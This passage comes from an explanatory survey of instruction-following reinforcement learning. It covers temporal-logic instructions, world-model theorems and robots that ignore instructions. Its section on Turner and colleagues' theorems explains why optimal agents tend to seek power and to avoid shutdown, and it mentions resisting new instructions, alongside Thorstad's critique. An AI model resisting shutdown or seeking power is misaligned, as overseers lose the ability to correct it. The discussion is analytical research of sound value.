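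### Formulas and memory

One way to give the robot a memory is to write the instruction in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events, and have a program work out what the robot should remember.

The basic statements, called propositions, are true or false at each step, for example "the robot is in the kitchen". A labelling function lists which of them hold in each state. Formulas combine propositions with "not" (¬), "and" (∧) and a few operators for time. X φ means that φ holds at the next step, F φ that it holds eventually, and G φ that it always holds. φ U ψ ("φ until ψ") means that ψ holds at some point and φ holds at every step before that. Some instructions for the corridor are:

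| Instruction | Formula |
|---|---|
| Go to the kitchen | F kitchen |
| Go to the kitchen, then the bedroom | F (kitchen ∧ F bedroom) |
| The same, but don't enter the bedroom first | ¬bedroom U (kitchen ∧ F bedroom) |
| Keep checking both rooms | G F kitchen ∧ G F bedroom |
| Stay out of the bedroom | G ¬bedroom |

Goals of this form return in a theorem about what an agent must know to achieve many of them.

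Standard algorithms translate any such formula into an automaton, a simple machine with finitely many states that reads the list of true propositions at each step. Its state records how much of the instruction the agent has carried out. For the third formula in the table, the automaton needs four states:

1. "Start". Entering the kitchen leads to "halfway", and entering the bedroom leads to "failed".
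2. "Halfway". Entering the bedroom leads to "done".
3. "Done", which never changes.
4. "Failed", which never changes either.

The robot now chooses its actions based on both the room and the automaton state, much as an instruction-conditioned policy uses the room and the instruction. In (hall, start) it goes left, and in (hall, halfway) it goes right. The reward is 1 for reaching "done". This is an ordinary Markov reward on the pairs of room and automaton state, because each pair contains everything the robot needs to remember.

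The values follow from the Bellman equation, one leg of the trip at a time. Being in the hall with only the bedroom left to visit is worth the familiar 0.976. Being in the kitchen at that stage is worth 0.857, since the robot first has to get back to the hall. For the start of the trip, the equation reads:

V(hall, start) = 0.9 × [0.8 × V(kitchen, halfway) + 0.2 × V(hall, start)]

This gives a score of 0.752. A robot that sees only which room it is in does best by going left from the hall about two-thirds of the time, which scores 0.344. Remembering whether it has been to the kitchen more than doubles the robot's score.

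An instruction like "keep checking both rooms" is never finished. For such instructions, researchers use Büchi automata, in which some states are marked. The agent fulfills the instruction if its behavior takes the automaton through marked states infinitely often. In the corridor, the automaton could pass through a marked state each time the robot has visited both rooms. In *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations*, Giuri, Jackermeier and Abate (2025) reward the agent for every visit to a marked state.

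With the automaton added, the instruction affects more than the reward. Entering the kitchen changes the robot's memory under "kitchen, then bedroom" but not under "stay out of the bedroom", so the dynamics of the room-memory pairs depend on the instruction. Because the dynamics of the rooms still don't, a program can run another instruction's automaton over the record of an old trip and work out the reward that the trip would have earned. This is a slightly more elaborate form of relabelling.

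*Contextual Pre-planning on Reward Machine Abstractions for Enhanced Transfer* (Azran, Danesh and colleagues, 2023) combines contextual Markov decision processes with reward machines, which are automata that also output rewards. Each context has its own machine. The machine for making coffee requires the robot to boil water, then put coffee in the cup, then pour in the water. All the machines use the same vocabulary of events, so a robot that has learned to make coffee in a mug can reuse most of its experience when its owner asks for coffee in a glass.

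At each step, their method calculates the best path through the machine and gives the agent the next event to bring about. It also adds a potential-based bonus for progress, using the value of the machine's current state as the potential. In the most complex of their tasks on small grids, agents needed 23 to 42 per cent less further training than with the next best method to reach an acceptable level on new tasks. Before any further training, they performed 12 to 37 per cent better. These gains depend on having a suitable machine for every context, which the experiments assume.

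### One policy for any formula

An agent with a single fixed formula can learn a separate policy for each state of the automaton. An agent that takes instructions will encounter new formulas, and therefore new automata, so it needs a way to interpret them.

In 2021, Vaezipoor and colleagues introduced LTL2Action, which feeds the formula itself to a neural network. After each step, the program rewrites the formula to leave only what the agent still has to do. For example, once the robot has been to the kitchen, F (kitchen ∧ F bedroom) becomes F bedroom. The network has to learn from experience what "eventually" and "until" mean, and the method can't handle instructions that never end.

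DeepLTL (Jackermeier and Abate, 2025) translates the formula into an automaton, finds paths that fulfil the instruction, and gives the policy the sequence of steps on one of them. Each step lists all combinations of propositions that would move the automaton forward. These lists become very long when many propositions can be true at once, since four independent propositions already have 16 combinations.

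Giuri and colleagues replaced the lists with short logical formulas. For instance, "a and not c" stands for four of the 16 combinations. They tested this in a chess-like environment where many propositions can hold together, and it outperformed earlier methods. A later paper with the same title, by Jackermeier, Giuri and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations*, develops the idea into a system called StructLTL, which follows a new instruction in these steps:

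1. Translate the formula into a Büchi automaton.
2. Search the automaton for paths that lead to a loop with a marked state.
3. For each step of a path, write one formula for what has to become true and another for what must not.
4. If there are several paths, choose the one with the highest estimated value from the current state.
5. Let the policy act on that path until the automaton changes state, then return to step 4 with the paths from there.

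The policy gives most weight to the current step but also takes the later ones into account. The later steps matter when one way of completing the first step makes the second impossible, as when a door locks behind the agent.

During training, the system draws random sequences of at most two steps. The agent receives a reward of 1 for completing the sequence and −1 for making a forbidden condition true, so nobody has to write a separate reward for each instruction.

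Jackermeier and colleagues tested the system in two simulated environments. In the first, a robot moves between coloured zones, and all green zones disappear once it enters a purple one. In the second, a warehouse, it carries crates and vases between regions. GenZ-LTL, one of the systems in the comparison, pursues one subgoal at a time and relies on hand-designed simplifications of what the robot observes, which don't work in the warehouse. The success rates, in per cent, are averages over eight tasks in the zones and ten in the warehouse, all with a definite end:

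| Method | Coloured zones | Warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| LTL2Action | 49 | 41 |
| GenZ-LTL | 81 | – |
| GenZ-LTL without the simplifications | 77 | 75 |
| DeepLTL | 89 | 77 |
| StructLTL | 95 | 93 |

On the three zone tasks that require planning ahead, GenZ-LTL succeeded 49 to 65 per cent of the time and StructLTL 92 to 94 per cent. On the other five tasks their success rates were about equal, and GenZ-LTL usually finished sooner. On a warehouse task that required picking up a crate and taking it to region B without putting it down on the way, StructLTL succeeded 95 per cent of the time, DeepLTL 67 per cent and LTL2Action 41 per cent.

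They also trained the systems on conditions that combine at most two propositions and tested them on conditions with three. StructLTL completed between 77 and 97 per cent of attempts at these tasks, while DeepLTL completed between 4 and 78 per cent. For instructions that never end, they counted the rounds each system completed in 1,000 steps. StructLTL did best on most of these instructions.

These success rates are much higher than those in the simulated houses, but the agent in the houses had to learn what commands meant from demonstrations, whereas StructLTL receives the meaning along with the formula. StructLTL also receives the true labels. In a real warehouse, a system would have to judge from camera images whether the robot is carrying a crate. Jackermeier and colleagues list this reliance on a known labelling function as a limitation.

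### Formulas and ordinary speech

The main argument for formal instructions is that their meaning is exact. A program can check whether any sequence of events satisfies a formula, so it can compute the reward without relying on a judge that might make mistakes. A formula's structure also shows how it relates to other formulas. Jackermeier and colleagues consider exact instructions especially attractive where safety matters and an ambiguous command could do harm.

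People don't speak temporal logic, though, so a person or a program has to translate their instructions into formulas and decide what any ambiguous wording means. For example, "Go to the kitchen, then the bedroom" could mean at least two of the formulas in the table above. Under one, the robot may visit the bedroom first as long as it returns there after the kitchen. Under the other, visiting the bedroom first fails the task.

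Even a single word such as "until" can mislead, because it can require more in temporal logic than in English. The formula ¬bedroom U kitchen, which seems to translate "Stay out of the bedroom until you have been to the kitchen", requires the robot to reach the kitchen eventually. A robot that waits in the hall forever violates the formula, though many owners would say that it had obeyed them.

The DRAGGN system interpreted 85 per cent of goal commands correctly. If a translator with that accuracy passed its formulas to a policy that succeeds 93 per cent of the time, and the errors were independent, the robot would do what the speaker asked in about 79 per cent of cases. This is only a rough illustration, because DRAGGN dates from 2017 and didn't translate into temporal logic. Current language models would probably make fewer mistakes with the same commands. StructLTL's success rates don't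 include translation errors, because its tests begin with the formula.

A better translator can reduce errors, but it can't resolve ambiguity from the sentence alone. The missing information has to come from the situation, from knowledge of the speaker or from asking a question. A formula lets somebody check the interpretation before the robot moves. A person who can't read the formula could still look at a few example trips and say which ones are acceptable.

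### Three ways to forbid something

A robot can follow "Stay out of the bedroom" without memory, because it only has to know where it is. Conditional prohibitions do require memory. For example, whether the warehouse robot may put down a crate depends on whether it has reached region B since picking the crate up. The earlier example of the blue room and the red hallway also requires memory, because a Markov reward on rooms gives the robot the same reward for the blue room whether or not it has already been in the hallway.

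A modeller can treat a prohibition as a penalty, as part of a formula or as a hard constraint. These choices lead to different behaviour when there is some risk of breaking the rule.

Suppose the robot has to go to the kitchen and stay out of the bedroom, and there are two routes to the kitchen. The short route takes two moves, but on the first move the robot slides into the bedroom with probability 0.05, which ends the episode. The long route takes 20 moves and is safe. Reaching the kitchen earns 1, and the discount factor is 0.9, so the long route is worth 0.9¹⁹, or 0.135. With a penalty of c for entering the bedroom, the short route is worth 0.95 × 0.9 − 0.05 × c, or 0.855 − 0.05c. Staying in place is worth 0.

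| Treatment of the prohibition | Both routes open | Only the short route open |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 10 | Short route | Short route |
| Penalty of 20 | Long route | Stays put |
| Formula: ¬bedroom U kitchen | Long route | Short route |
| Constraint: risk of at most 1 per cent | Long route | Stays put |

With a penalty, the robot weighs the violation against everything else, so a penalty that keeps it out of the bedroom in one home may fail in the next. Here the penalty has to exceed 14.4 before the robot takes the long route. If that route took only 10 moves, 9.4 would be enough. In a well-known test grid with a fire in one square, Abel and colleagues designed a reward for two extremely cautious policies. Next to the fire, these policies move only at right angles to it and rely on slips to make progress. The usual reward of 1 for the goal and −1 for the fire led the learner to slightly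 different policies.

A robot that maximises its chance of fulfilling the formula ignores time, so it takes the long route however long it is. It also accepts the 5 per cent risk when there is no other way, since staying put never fulfils the instruction.

A hard constraint makes the problem a constrained Markov decision process, in which the robot maximises its reward among the policies that keep the risk below a limit. Skalse and Abate prove that no single Markov reward ranks all policies as "maximise this reward, but only once that one reaches a threshold" does, except in special cases, such as when the two rewards already agree on the ranking. A well-chosen penalty may still give the same best policy, as the penalty of 20 does here, but a designer would have to know the flat to choose it.

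Constraints can also express tasks that a single reward can't. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) returns to the task of using each of two actions in exactly one state. With a discount of 0.9, the discounted number of times the agent takes the second action is 10 if it always does so and 0 if it never does. Requiring this number to be at least 2 and at most 8 admits the two correct deterministic policies and excludes the other two. Miura proves that enough thresholds can separate any set of acceptable deterministic policies from the unacceptable ones, provided no policy in one group behaves exactly like one in the other.

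However, a randomised policy can meet both requirements without following the instruction. For example, an agent that tosses a coin in both states takes the second action 5 times by this count, but it often uses the same action in both states. The thresholds apply only to averages over many runs, while the instruction applies to each run.

How an agent learns also affects which of the three treatments it ends up with. StructLTL receives its prohibitions as formulas but learns them through a penalty, a reward of −1. In the example, a penalty of 1 makes the short route worth 0.805, so a robot trained this way would take it and violate the formula. With a discount factor of 0.999, the long route would be better because the delay would barely reduce its value.

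Some prohibitions are also beyond linear temporal logic, because its formulas describe only what happens on a trip, not what could have happened. For example, "Always be able to get back to the start" requires the robot to keep a return possible, even if it never goes back. Skalse and Abate call such tasks modal. If the designer knows the environment, an ordinary reward can express them, for instance by penalising every state from which there is no way back. But someone has to find all these states first, and they differ between environments.

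They suggest letting the reward depend on the dynamics as well. The agent would learn how well it could return from each state, as a second task that it practises but need not carry out. Its main reward would shrink wherever returning was impossible. They argue that this would also make agents more robust, because a robot that avoids states close to danger has some margin for error if its training simulation underestimated the risk. They have only sketched this method and have not tested it.

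## What the ability to follow many instructions implies about an agent

Skalse and Abate sketch an agent that would learn about its surroundings as a separate task. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent that can follow a wide enough range of instructions has already learned about its surroundings, whether or not anybody designed it to. An observer can work out the transition probabilities of the environment from how such an agent responds to instructions.

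The result bears on an old dispute over whether agents need a model of their environment. Model-based agents estimate the environment's dynamics and plan with the estimate, while model-free agents learn a policy or action values directly, as the networks of Schaul and colleagues do. In 1991, Rodney Brooks argued that intelligent behaviour doesn't require an internal model, because the world is its own best model. Doing without one would be convenient, since accurate models of real environments are hard to learn, but Richens and colleagues conclude that agents with general abilities can't avoid learning one.

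### Environments without rewards

The setting is a reward-free environment, which consists only of states, actions and transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a). It has finitely many states and at least two actions, its dynamics don't change over time, and the agent can get from any state to any other. The continuing version of the corridor meets these conditions. The task version doesn't, because the robot can't leave a room once it is inside. A home where the robot can permanently break a vase doesn't meet them either.

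Instructions take the form of goals in linear temporal logic. A simple goal names some states or actions and a time, which is now, the next step or eventually. There are two ways to combine simple goals:

- A sequence requires the agent to achieve several sub-goals in order. Its depth n is the number of sub-goals, so "go to the kitchen, then the bedroom" has depth 2.
- An either-or goal joins several sequences, and the agent only has to complete one of them. Its depth is that of the longest sequence.

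For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine or find an engineer and report the fault. It does better to look for an engineer if the repair is difficult, and to try the repair if engineers are hard to find. Its choice therefore contains information about how likely each plan is to work, which the proof uses.

Real agents aren't perfect, so the theorem allows a failure rate δ between 0 and 1. For every goal ψ of depth n or less, the agent's policy π has to satisfy:

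P(π achieves ψ) ≥ (1 − δ) × the highest probability that any policy could reach

If the best possible policy achieves a goal 80 per cent of the time, an agent with δ = 0.1 has to achieve it at least 72 per cent of the time. This condition concerns only the agent's competence, not how it works inside or how it learned.

The theorem applies to any agent of this kind with n above 1 and δ below 1, provided that it sees the full state and doesn't choose its actions at random. Its policy then determines an estimate P̂ of every transition probability P, with an error of at most:

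|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

### Reading probabilities off first moves

Suppose that the corridor robot is in the bedroom, and somebody wants to find out how often going left from the hall takes it to the kitchen. They give it this instruction, with some number in place of k:

The agent is told to do one of two things. It can move left first, then try going left from the hall five times and reach the kitchen at most k times. Or it can move right first, then make the same five tries and reach the kitchen more than k times.

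The robot returns to the hall after each try. It can always get there eventually, so only the five tries are uncertain, and the number of successes follows a binomial distribution. With P = 0.8, the chances of completing each branch are:

| k | At most k successes | More than k successes | Better first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000 | 1.000 | Right |
| 1 | 0.007 | 0.993 | Right |
| 2 | 0.058 | 0.942 | Right |
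| 3 | 0.263 | 0.737 | Right |
| 4 | 0.672 | 0.328 | Left |
| 5 | 1.000 | 0.000 | Left |

A robot with δ = 0.1 has to pick the better branch in every row, because the worse one is never within 10 per cent of it. Its first move therefore changes from right to left at k = 4. We estimate P by dividing this value of k by the number of tries, which gives 4/5 = 0.8.

The estimate is exactly right partly by luck, because with this failure rate any probability from about 0.67 to 0.88 could have led to a change at k = 4. The method finds the median number of successes, which five tries locate only roughly. More tries give a finer estimate but a deeper goal. The first move is one sub-goal and each try adds two (going left from the hall, and the outcome), so five tries make a goal of depth 11 and fifty tries make one of depth 101. The theorem guarantees an error of at most 0.19 at depth 11 and at most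 0.06 at depth 101.

The general procedure is:

1. Choose a state, an action and a possible next state, and a number of tries N.
2. Give the agent the either-or goal for k = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and note its first move each time.
3. Find the smallest k for which the agent starts on the "at most k" branch, and divide it by N.
4. Repeat this for every other combination of state, action and next state.

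The procedure uses only the agent's first move, so the agent never has to carry out any of these instructions. The procedure also doesn't examine the agent's internal activity, and Richens and colleagues contrast it with interpretability research, which searches for world models there.

In the corridor, the action values of Schaul and colleagues would make P much easier to find. An observer who knows the discount and sees that going left has a value of 0.976 under "kitchen" can solve the Bellman equation for P and get 0.8. But the theorem requires only the agent's choices, so it also covers agents that don't compute any values.

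Planning derives a policy from a model and a goal. Inverse reinforcement learning, which Fu and colleagues used in their simulated houses, infers the goal from a model and a policy. Richens and colleagues recover the model from policies and goals.

### How accurate the model has to be

The bound depends more on the depth of the goals than on the failure rate. A robot that is only a tenth as successful as the best possible one has δ = 0.9. If it is still that successful on goals of depth 901, its policy determines P to within 0.06. An agent that succeeds even occasionally at very long tasks must therefore have learned the dynamics quite precisely.

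Rare events are an exception. If an action leads to some state only one time in a hundred, then with δ = 0.1 and n = 101 the bound on the error is 0.015, which is larger than the probability of the event. The agent could be this competent without having learned that the event ever happens.

At depth 1 the formula divides by zero, so it guarantees nothing. Richens and colleagues separately consider one-step goals, which the agent has to achieve with its next action. They prove that even a policy that is optimal for all such goals sets no limits on any transition probability. For example, suppose that left and right have the same effects. Every choice is then optimal, whatever those effects are, so the choices are compatible with any value of P from 0 to 1.

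Such a policy can still show which action is better. If the robot goes left when it has to be in the kitchen at the next step, then going left must be at least as likely as going right to take it there. But the choice doesn't show how likely going left is to work, because the robot would make the same move if the wheels slipped nine times out of ten.

Most of the instructions in the corridor example likewise require the robot to know which way the rooms are but not how often its wheels slip. The slip rate, like the warning about the slippery floor, matters only if the robot has an alternative to walking, such as calling a second robot.

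*Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) measures how much a single optimal policy reveals about the environment. An observer who initially considers every possible environment equally likely gains |S| · log₂|A| bits of information by learning which policy is optimal, where |S| is the number of states and |A| the number of actions. For an environment with three states and two actions, like the corridor, that is three bits, one for the better action in each room. Narrowing a single probability from the range 0 to 1 down to a range of 0.02 would take more than five bits. An observer can recover the full model only from the agent's responses to many different goals.

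### An experiment with twenty states

Richens and colleagues tested the idea in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, in which each action has at most five possible outcomes. Their agents learned from records of random movement, between 500 and 10,000 steps long. There are 100 combinations of state and action, so the agents saw each one between 5 and 100 times on average. The table shows the average error of the recovered probabilities, over ten agents for each amount of experience:

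| Steps of experience | Goals up to depth 10 | Depth 50 | Depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

None of these agents met the conditions of the theorem. They always failed some goals completely, however much experience they had, so their worst-case failure rate was 1 and the bound guaranteed nothing. A low average failure rate on deep goals was still enough for the procedure to work, and the error shrank with depth at about the rate that the theorem gives for competent agents.

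But the agents were model-based. Each one estimated the transition probabilities from its records and used the estimates to choose its first move. The procedure had no access to these estimates, so the experiment shows that it can recover a model from behaviour alone, but not that a model-free agent would contain one.

This design also explains why deeper goals hardly helped the agents with 500 steps of experience. Their estimates were poor, and no number of questions can reveal more than an agent has learned. Richens and colleagues make a related point in theory: if we assume only that an agent acts competently by the standards of its own model, the same procedure recovers that model, including its mistakes. The owner of the corridor robot could use it to learn that her robot's model predicts slipping half the time.

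### Random choices and hidden states

The theorem assumes that the agent sees the full state and never acts at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions.

An agent that chooses at random may not reveal what it knows. Suppose the corridor robot tosses a coin to decide which branch of an either-or goal to attempt, and then does its best. It picks the better branch half the time, so it is at least half as successful as the best policy. It meets the competence condition with δ = 0.5, but its choice of branch reveals nothing about the wheels. Cifuentes therefore requires δ to be below one half. A robot with a lower failure rate can still randomise, but must favour the better branch whenever the difference between the two is large.

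The guarantee is weaker, and it requires knowing how often the agent makes each first move. With P = 0.8 and δ = 0.1, the error after fifty tries is at most 0.10 instead of 0.06. After five tries the bound is 0.54, which is practically useless.

Cifuentes proves that the same guarantee holds for hidden states, even if the robot has no working sensors and every room looks the same to it. The robot can complete either branch by making the right first move and then moving at random for as long as it takes. It will eventually have gone left from the hall five times, though it won't know when. It needs knowledge only for the first move, when it has to choose the likelier branch, and this choice reveals the slip rate just as before.

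Cifuentes points out that this depends on defining goals by the true state, which lets an agent achieve a goal without noticing. If goals referred only to what the agent observes, a blind robot could be optimal without knowing anything about the corridor. People usually care about the true state (an owner wants the robot to be in the kitchen, not just to register that it is), but a robot trained on rewards from its own camera images would have goals about its observations. The argument also needs unlimited time, because moving at random would not be good enough with a discount or a deadline.

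Cifuentes also shows that simpler goals, with only two branches, are enough. Written out in full, an either-or goal about fifty tries has about 10¹⁵ branches, one for every possible series of successes and failures. In the corridor, a two-branch goal could be to either start left and then reach the kitchen on each of the next r tries, or start right and then slip on the next try. The chances of these are 0.8ʳ and 0.2, so an optimal robot starts left when r is 7 (0.210) but right when r is 8 (0.168). These two choices alone show that P is between 0.797 and 0.812. Richens and colleagues used goals of this simpler form in their experiment, and Cifuentes proves that the error shrinks roughly in proportion to log n / n, faster than the general bound.

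### Having a model and using it

Richens and colleagues stress that their theorem shows a world model exists in the policy, not that the agent uses it to plan. The corridor robot could pass the whole test with a list that gives the right first move for every instruction. One could work out the slip rate from the list, but the robot would never use that rate in a calculation. For many instructions the list would be impractically long, which is a reason to expect something more compact, but the theorem doesn't establish what form that would take.

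Disagreements about whether an agent "has a world model" are often about this distinction. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, notes that the term covers learned simulators, video generators and predictive models, and that some people also count policies as implicit models. Zhu writes that an agent can learn a policy without an explicit model, though acting effectively often requires capturing some of the dynamics implicitly. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026) describes the world models of current language-model agents as partial and spread across prompts, network weights, databases, tools and controlling code, which makes them hard to inspect and update.

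Even an agent with an explicit model may not benefit from it. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) gave agents access to an external simulator and examined how willingly, correctly and consistently they used it. As the title indicates, the agents did not use it well.

An agent that obeys ordinary instructions also doesn't necessarily have an accurate model. The either-or goals are easy to put into words, but nobody gives a household robot instructions like these, and it may have no sensible response to them. A robot could carry out every ordinary request its owner makes and still respond at random if she asked for "at most four successes in five tries". The theorem doesn't apply to this robot, because it isn't competent at the goals the proof uses.

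Agents that take formulas as instructions come closest to meeting the conditions. Richens and colleagues suggest applying their procedure to systems such as DeepLTL, to recover their models and find mistakes. This would be a real test, since these systems learn without being given the dynamics. But it could easily fail. StructLTL, for example, trains on sequences of at most two steps, and is not guaranteed to respond correctly to a goal with a hundred.

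Richens and colleagues think this could be useful for safety. Several proposals for checking an agent's plans need an accurate model of its environment, which people may not have when the agent knows more than they do. If the agent is competent enough, people could extract the model from its behaviour, and the model would improve as the agent improved. So far this has worked in an environment with 20 states, and the procedure requires a list of all the states.

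The theorem also concerns new instructions in a familiar environment, and adapting to new environments requires more. Suppose that in the owner's home the hall light and the heating always come on together. To follow instructions there, the robot only has to predict that both will be on, not know whether one switches on the other. That knowledge would matter if an electrician rewired the light. Richens and colleagues combine their theorem with an earlier one about changing environments to show that an agent can be optimal for every goal in one environment without this causal knowledge.

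### Four rooms and two doors

Other researchers have also held the dynamics fixed and varied the goal. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) study which actions are optimal for most rewards. They find that optimal policies tend to keep options open, because most goals are easier to reach from places that lead to many other places.

Suppose a robot stands in a hall with two doors that lock behind it. The left door opens onto a passage to the study only. The right door opens onto a passage to the kitchen, the bedroom and the bathroom. The robot always reaches one of these four rooms after the same number of steps and stays there. Only these rooms have rewards.

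Any four different rewards, say 1, 2, 3 and 4, can be distributed among the rooms in 24 ways. The left door is best only when the study has the 4, which happens in 6 of the 24 cases. In each of these 6 cases, swapping the study's reward with the kitchen's, the bedroom's or the bathroom's puts the best room behind the right door. Each case that favours the left door therefore corresponds to three that favour the right one, so the right door is best in the other 18 cases.

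This argument works for any four different numbers. It requires only that the part of the building behind the right door contain a copy of the part behind the left door, plus something more. Turner and colleagues prove general versions for environments with this kind of symmetry, including many in which somebody can shut the agent down. Shutdown leaves the agent in a single state permanently, like a door with one room behind it, so under most rewards the agent does better by avoiding it. The question of whether this gives an agent a reason to resist a new instruction comes up again with language-model agents.

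They define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. The power of a state s is its best possible value, averaged over many rewards R:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ · E[V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the value of s under the best policy for R. The formula subtracts the reward of s because the agent is already there and can't change it. The factor in front turns a sum over all future steps into an average per step. If each room's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the passage to the study has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number. The passage to the other three rooms has a power of 3/4, the average of the largest of three such numbers. An action "seeks power" in this technical sense if it leads to states with more power.

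In the reward-only case, each instruction selects a reward. If the owner names one of the four rooms, going right is correct for three of the four possible instructions. A robot that must choose a door before hearing the instruction should also go right, because it can then comply three times out of four. But once the owner has said "study", the optimal robot goes left. The theorem describes the share of rewards that favour an action, and it doesn't predict that an agent will act against the reward it has. It matters most to someone who doesn't know which reward the agent will have.

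### Does counting rewards predict anything?

One objection is that people don't give every instruction equally often. If the owner works from home and sends the robot to the study on nine trips out of ten, the left door is best 90 per cent of the time. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that what optimal policies tend to do seems to depend on one's beliefs about the reward. They respond by applying the swapping argument to those beliefs. Any of the four rooms could be the owner's favourite, and in three of those four cases the right door is usually best.

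That is true, but it doesn't help predict what this robot will do, because its owner has only one pattern. The count is informative when there is no reason to expect the rewards to favour one side, for instance when training has shaped the agent's goals in ways nobody intended. It is much less informative about instructions that somebody chose with the building in mind.

Another objection is that trained agents aren't optimal. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), starts with optimal policies and then extends the theory to learned ones. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) makes this extension by replacing optimality with a weaker condition. A decision-maker is retargetable from A to B if changing a parameter, such as its goal, can switch its choice from A to B. In one of the paper's examples,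 the decision-maker takes a number from 1 to 6 and picks A if the number is 1 and B otherwise. It picks B for five of the six numbers without maximising anything. A decision-maker that picks A whatever the parameter is not retargetable from A to B.

Suppose the robot in the hall heads for the named room only 60 per cent of the time and otherwise picks a door at random. It takes the right-hand door 80 per cent of the time when the owner names one of the three rooms behind it, and 20 per cent of the time when she says "study". Although this robot is far from optimal, it is still more likely to take the right-hand door for three of the four instructions.

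This is a good reply, and it applies to instruction-following agents in particular. An agent that follows instructions is retargetable almost by definition, provided it responds to enough of them. An instruction-blind policy is not retargetable, because changing the instruction never changes what it does. A robot that has learned only the word "kitchen", and goes left whenever it hears anything else, takes the right door for one instruction in four.

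Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, raises the more basic problem that power can be useful for a wide range of goals without agents being likely to pursue it. Many writers infer the pursuit from the usefulness, but Thorstad argues that agents usually have several goals and won't sacrifice all the others to one. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank to get it, even if he could get away with it. The argument that AI could permanently disempower humanity requires the even stronger claim that agents will pursue power to a catastrophic degree. Thorstad argues that neither informal arguments nor theorems like that of Turner and colleagues establish this.

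Competing goals can make a large difference in the four-room example. Suppose each room's reward is again a random number between 0 and 1, but the robot has to break the right door to get through it and counts this as a loss of 0.5. The right door is then worth taking only if the best room behind it has a reward more than 0.5 higher than the study's, which happens in about 27 per cent of cases, compared with 75 per cent when the door is open. The swapping argument no longer applies, because the loss stays with the right door however we exchange the rooms' rewards.

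A real agent's learned values determine whether it resembles the robot with the open door or the one that minds breaking it, and the theorem does not specify those values. Turner and colleagues make no claims about when large-scale power-seeking by AI could become plausible.

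## Robots that ignore what they are told

An instruction-conditioned policy receives the instruction as an input but can ignore it. A robot told to go to the bedroom can head for the kitchen because using the instruction barely improved its performance in training.

Suppose the owner of the corridor robot says "kitchen" 95 per cent of the time. A robot that always goes left earns 0.95 × 0.976, or 0.927 on average, while a robot that listens earns 0.976. A robot that ignores its owner loses half the value when she names both rooms equally often, but only 5 per cent here. A learner with limited experience may never detect the difference.

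Researchers have found this fault in vision-language-action models. These are robot policies that start from a pretrained vision and language model and turn camera images and a text instruction into movements. Some of these robots react to the words but not to the objects the words refer to, which is a different fault but easy to confuse with the first.

### When the scene gives the instruction away

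Vision-language-action models learn mostly by imitation. Training raises the probability that the policy gives to the actions people took when demonstrating tasks. In *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) derive a limit on how much the instruction can help such a policy.

The derivation uses entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. For outcomes with probabilities p, the entropy is −Σ p · log₂ p. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain outcome has 0. The owner's choice of room, with probabilities of 95% and 5%, has an entropy of 0.29 bits.

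Let v be the scene that the cameras show, ℓ the instruction and a the demonstrator's action. H(ℓ | v) is the uncertainty about the instruction for somebody who sees only the scene. H(ℓ | a, v) is the uncertainty that remains once they also see the action. The difference is the information that the action carries about the instruction:

I(ℓ; a | v) = H(ℓ | v) − H(ℓ | a, v) ≤ H(ℓ | v)

The inequality holds because the remaining uncertainty can't be negative. This information also equals the amount by which the instruction reduces uncertainty about the action:

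I(ℓ; a | v) = H(a | v) − H(a | v, ℓ)

Imitation training minimises the average of −log π(a | v, ℓ), which can't fall below H(a | v, ℓ). For a policy that sees only the images, the minimum is H(a | v). The best image-only policy therefore has a training loss at most H(ℓ | v) higher than that of the best policy with instructions. In the corridor, if demonstrators always head for the named room, a robot that uses the instructions can reach a loss of 0. A robot that sees only the images does best by going left with probability 0.95, which gives a loss of 0.29 bits per move.

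Varied commands don't help if the robot can predict them from the scene. Suppose the owner names the rooms equally often, but always asks for the kitchen when the hall light is on and for the bedroom when it is off. Her commands have an entropy of 1 bit, but their entropy given the state of the light is 0. A robot that chooses the room by the light imitates the demonstrations perfectly and earns the full 0.976 without hearing the commands.

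In robot datasets, the instruction can often be guessed from the image alone, because people tend to record one task many times in the same scene. If there is a drawer in the picture, the instruction is probably to open or close it. Xu and colleagues trained a classifier to guess the instruction from one random frame of a recording. On part of LIBERO, a widely used collection of simulated tasks, the remaining uncertainty over ten instructions was 1.6 × 10⁻⁹, practically zero. On their own data, with 75 instructions, it was 0.072, less than 2 per cent of what it would be if the instructions were equally common and the images gave no clue. These figures probably understate the uncertainty when the robot has to choose an object, because a random frame may show the arm already holding one.

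The bound doesn't prove that a robot will ignore its instructions. If H(ℓ | v) is small but above zero, following the instructions still gives the lowest loss, though only by a small margin. If it is zero, steering by the light and obeying the words fit the demonstrations equally well, and the robot may learn either. Xu and colleagues expect it to learn to rely on the scene, because each recording contains many different images but only one sentence, and a policy that ignores the sentence is simpler.

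### Robots trained without instructions

Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, use the same bound and tested how well a robot does with images alone. They trained one model with instructions and another of the same design with the instructions masked. The success rates, in per cent, are from RoboCasa, a set of 24 simulated tabletop tasks, and the four parts of LIBERO:

| Test | With instructions | Images only |
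|---|---|---|
| RoboCasa | 47.8 | 44.6 |
| LIBERO Spatial | 97.8 | 90.2 |
| LIBERO Object | 98.8 | 99.6 |
| LIBERO Long | 92.0 | 86.0 |
| LIBERO Goal | 97.4 | 9.8 |

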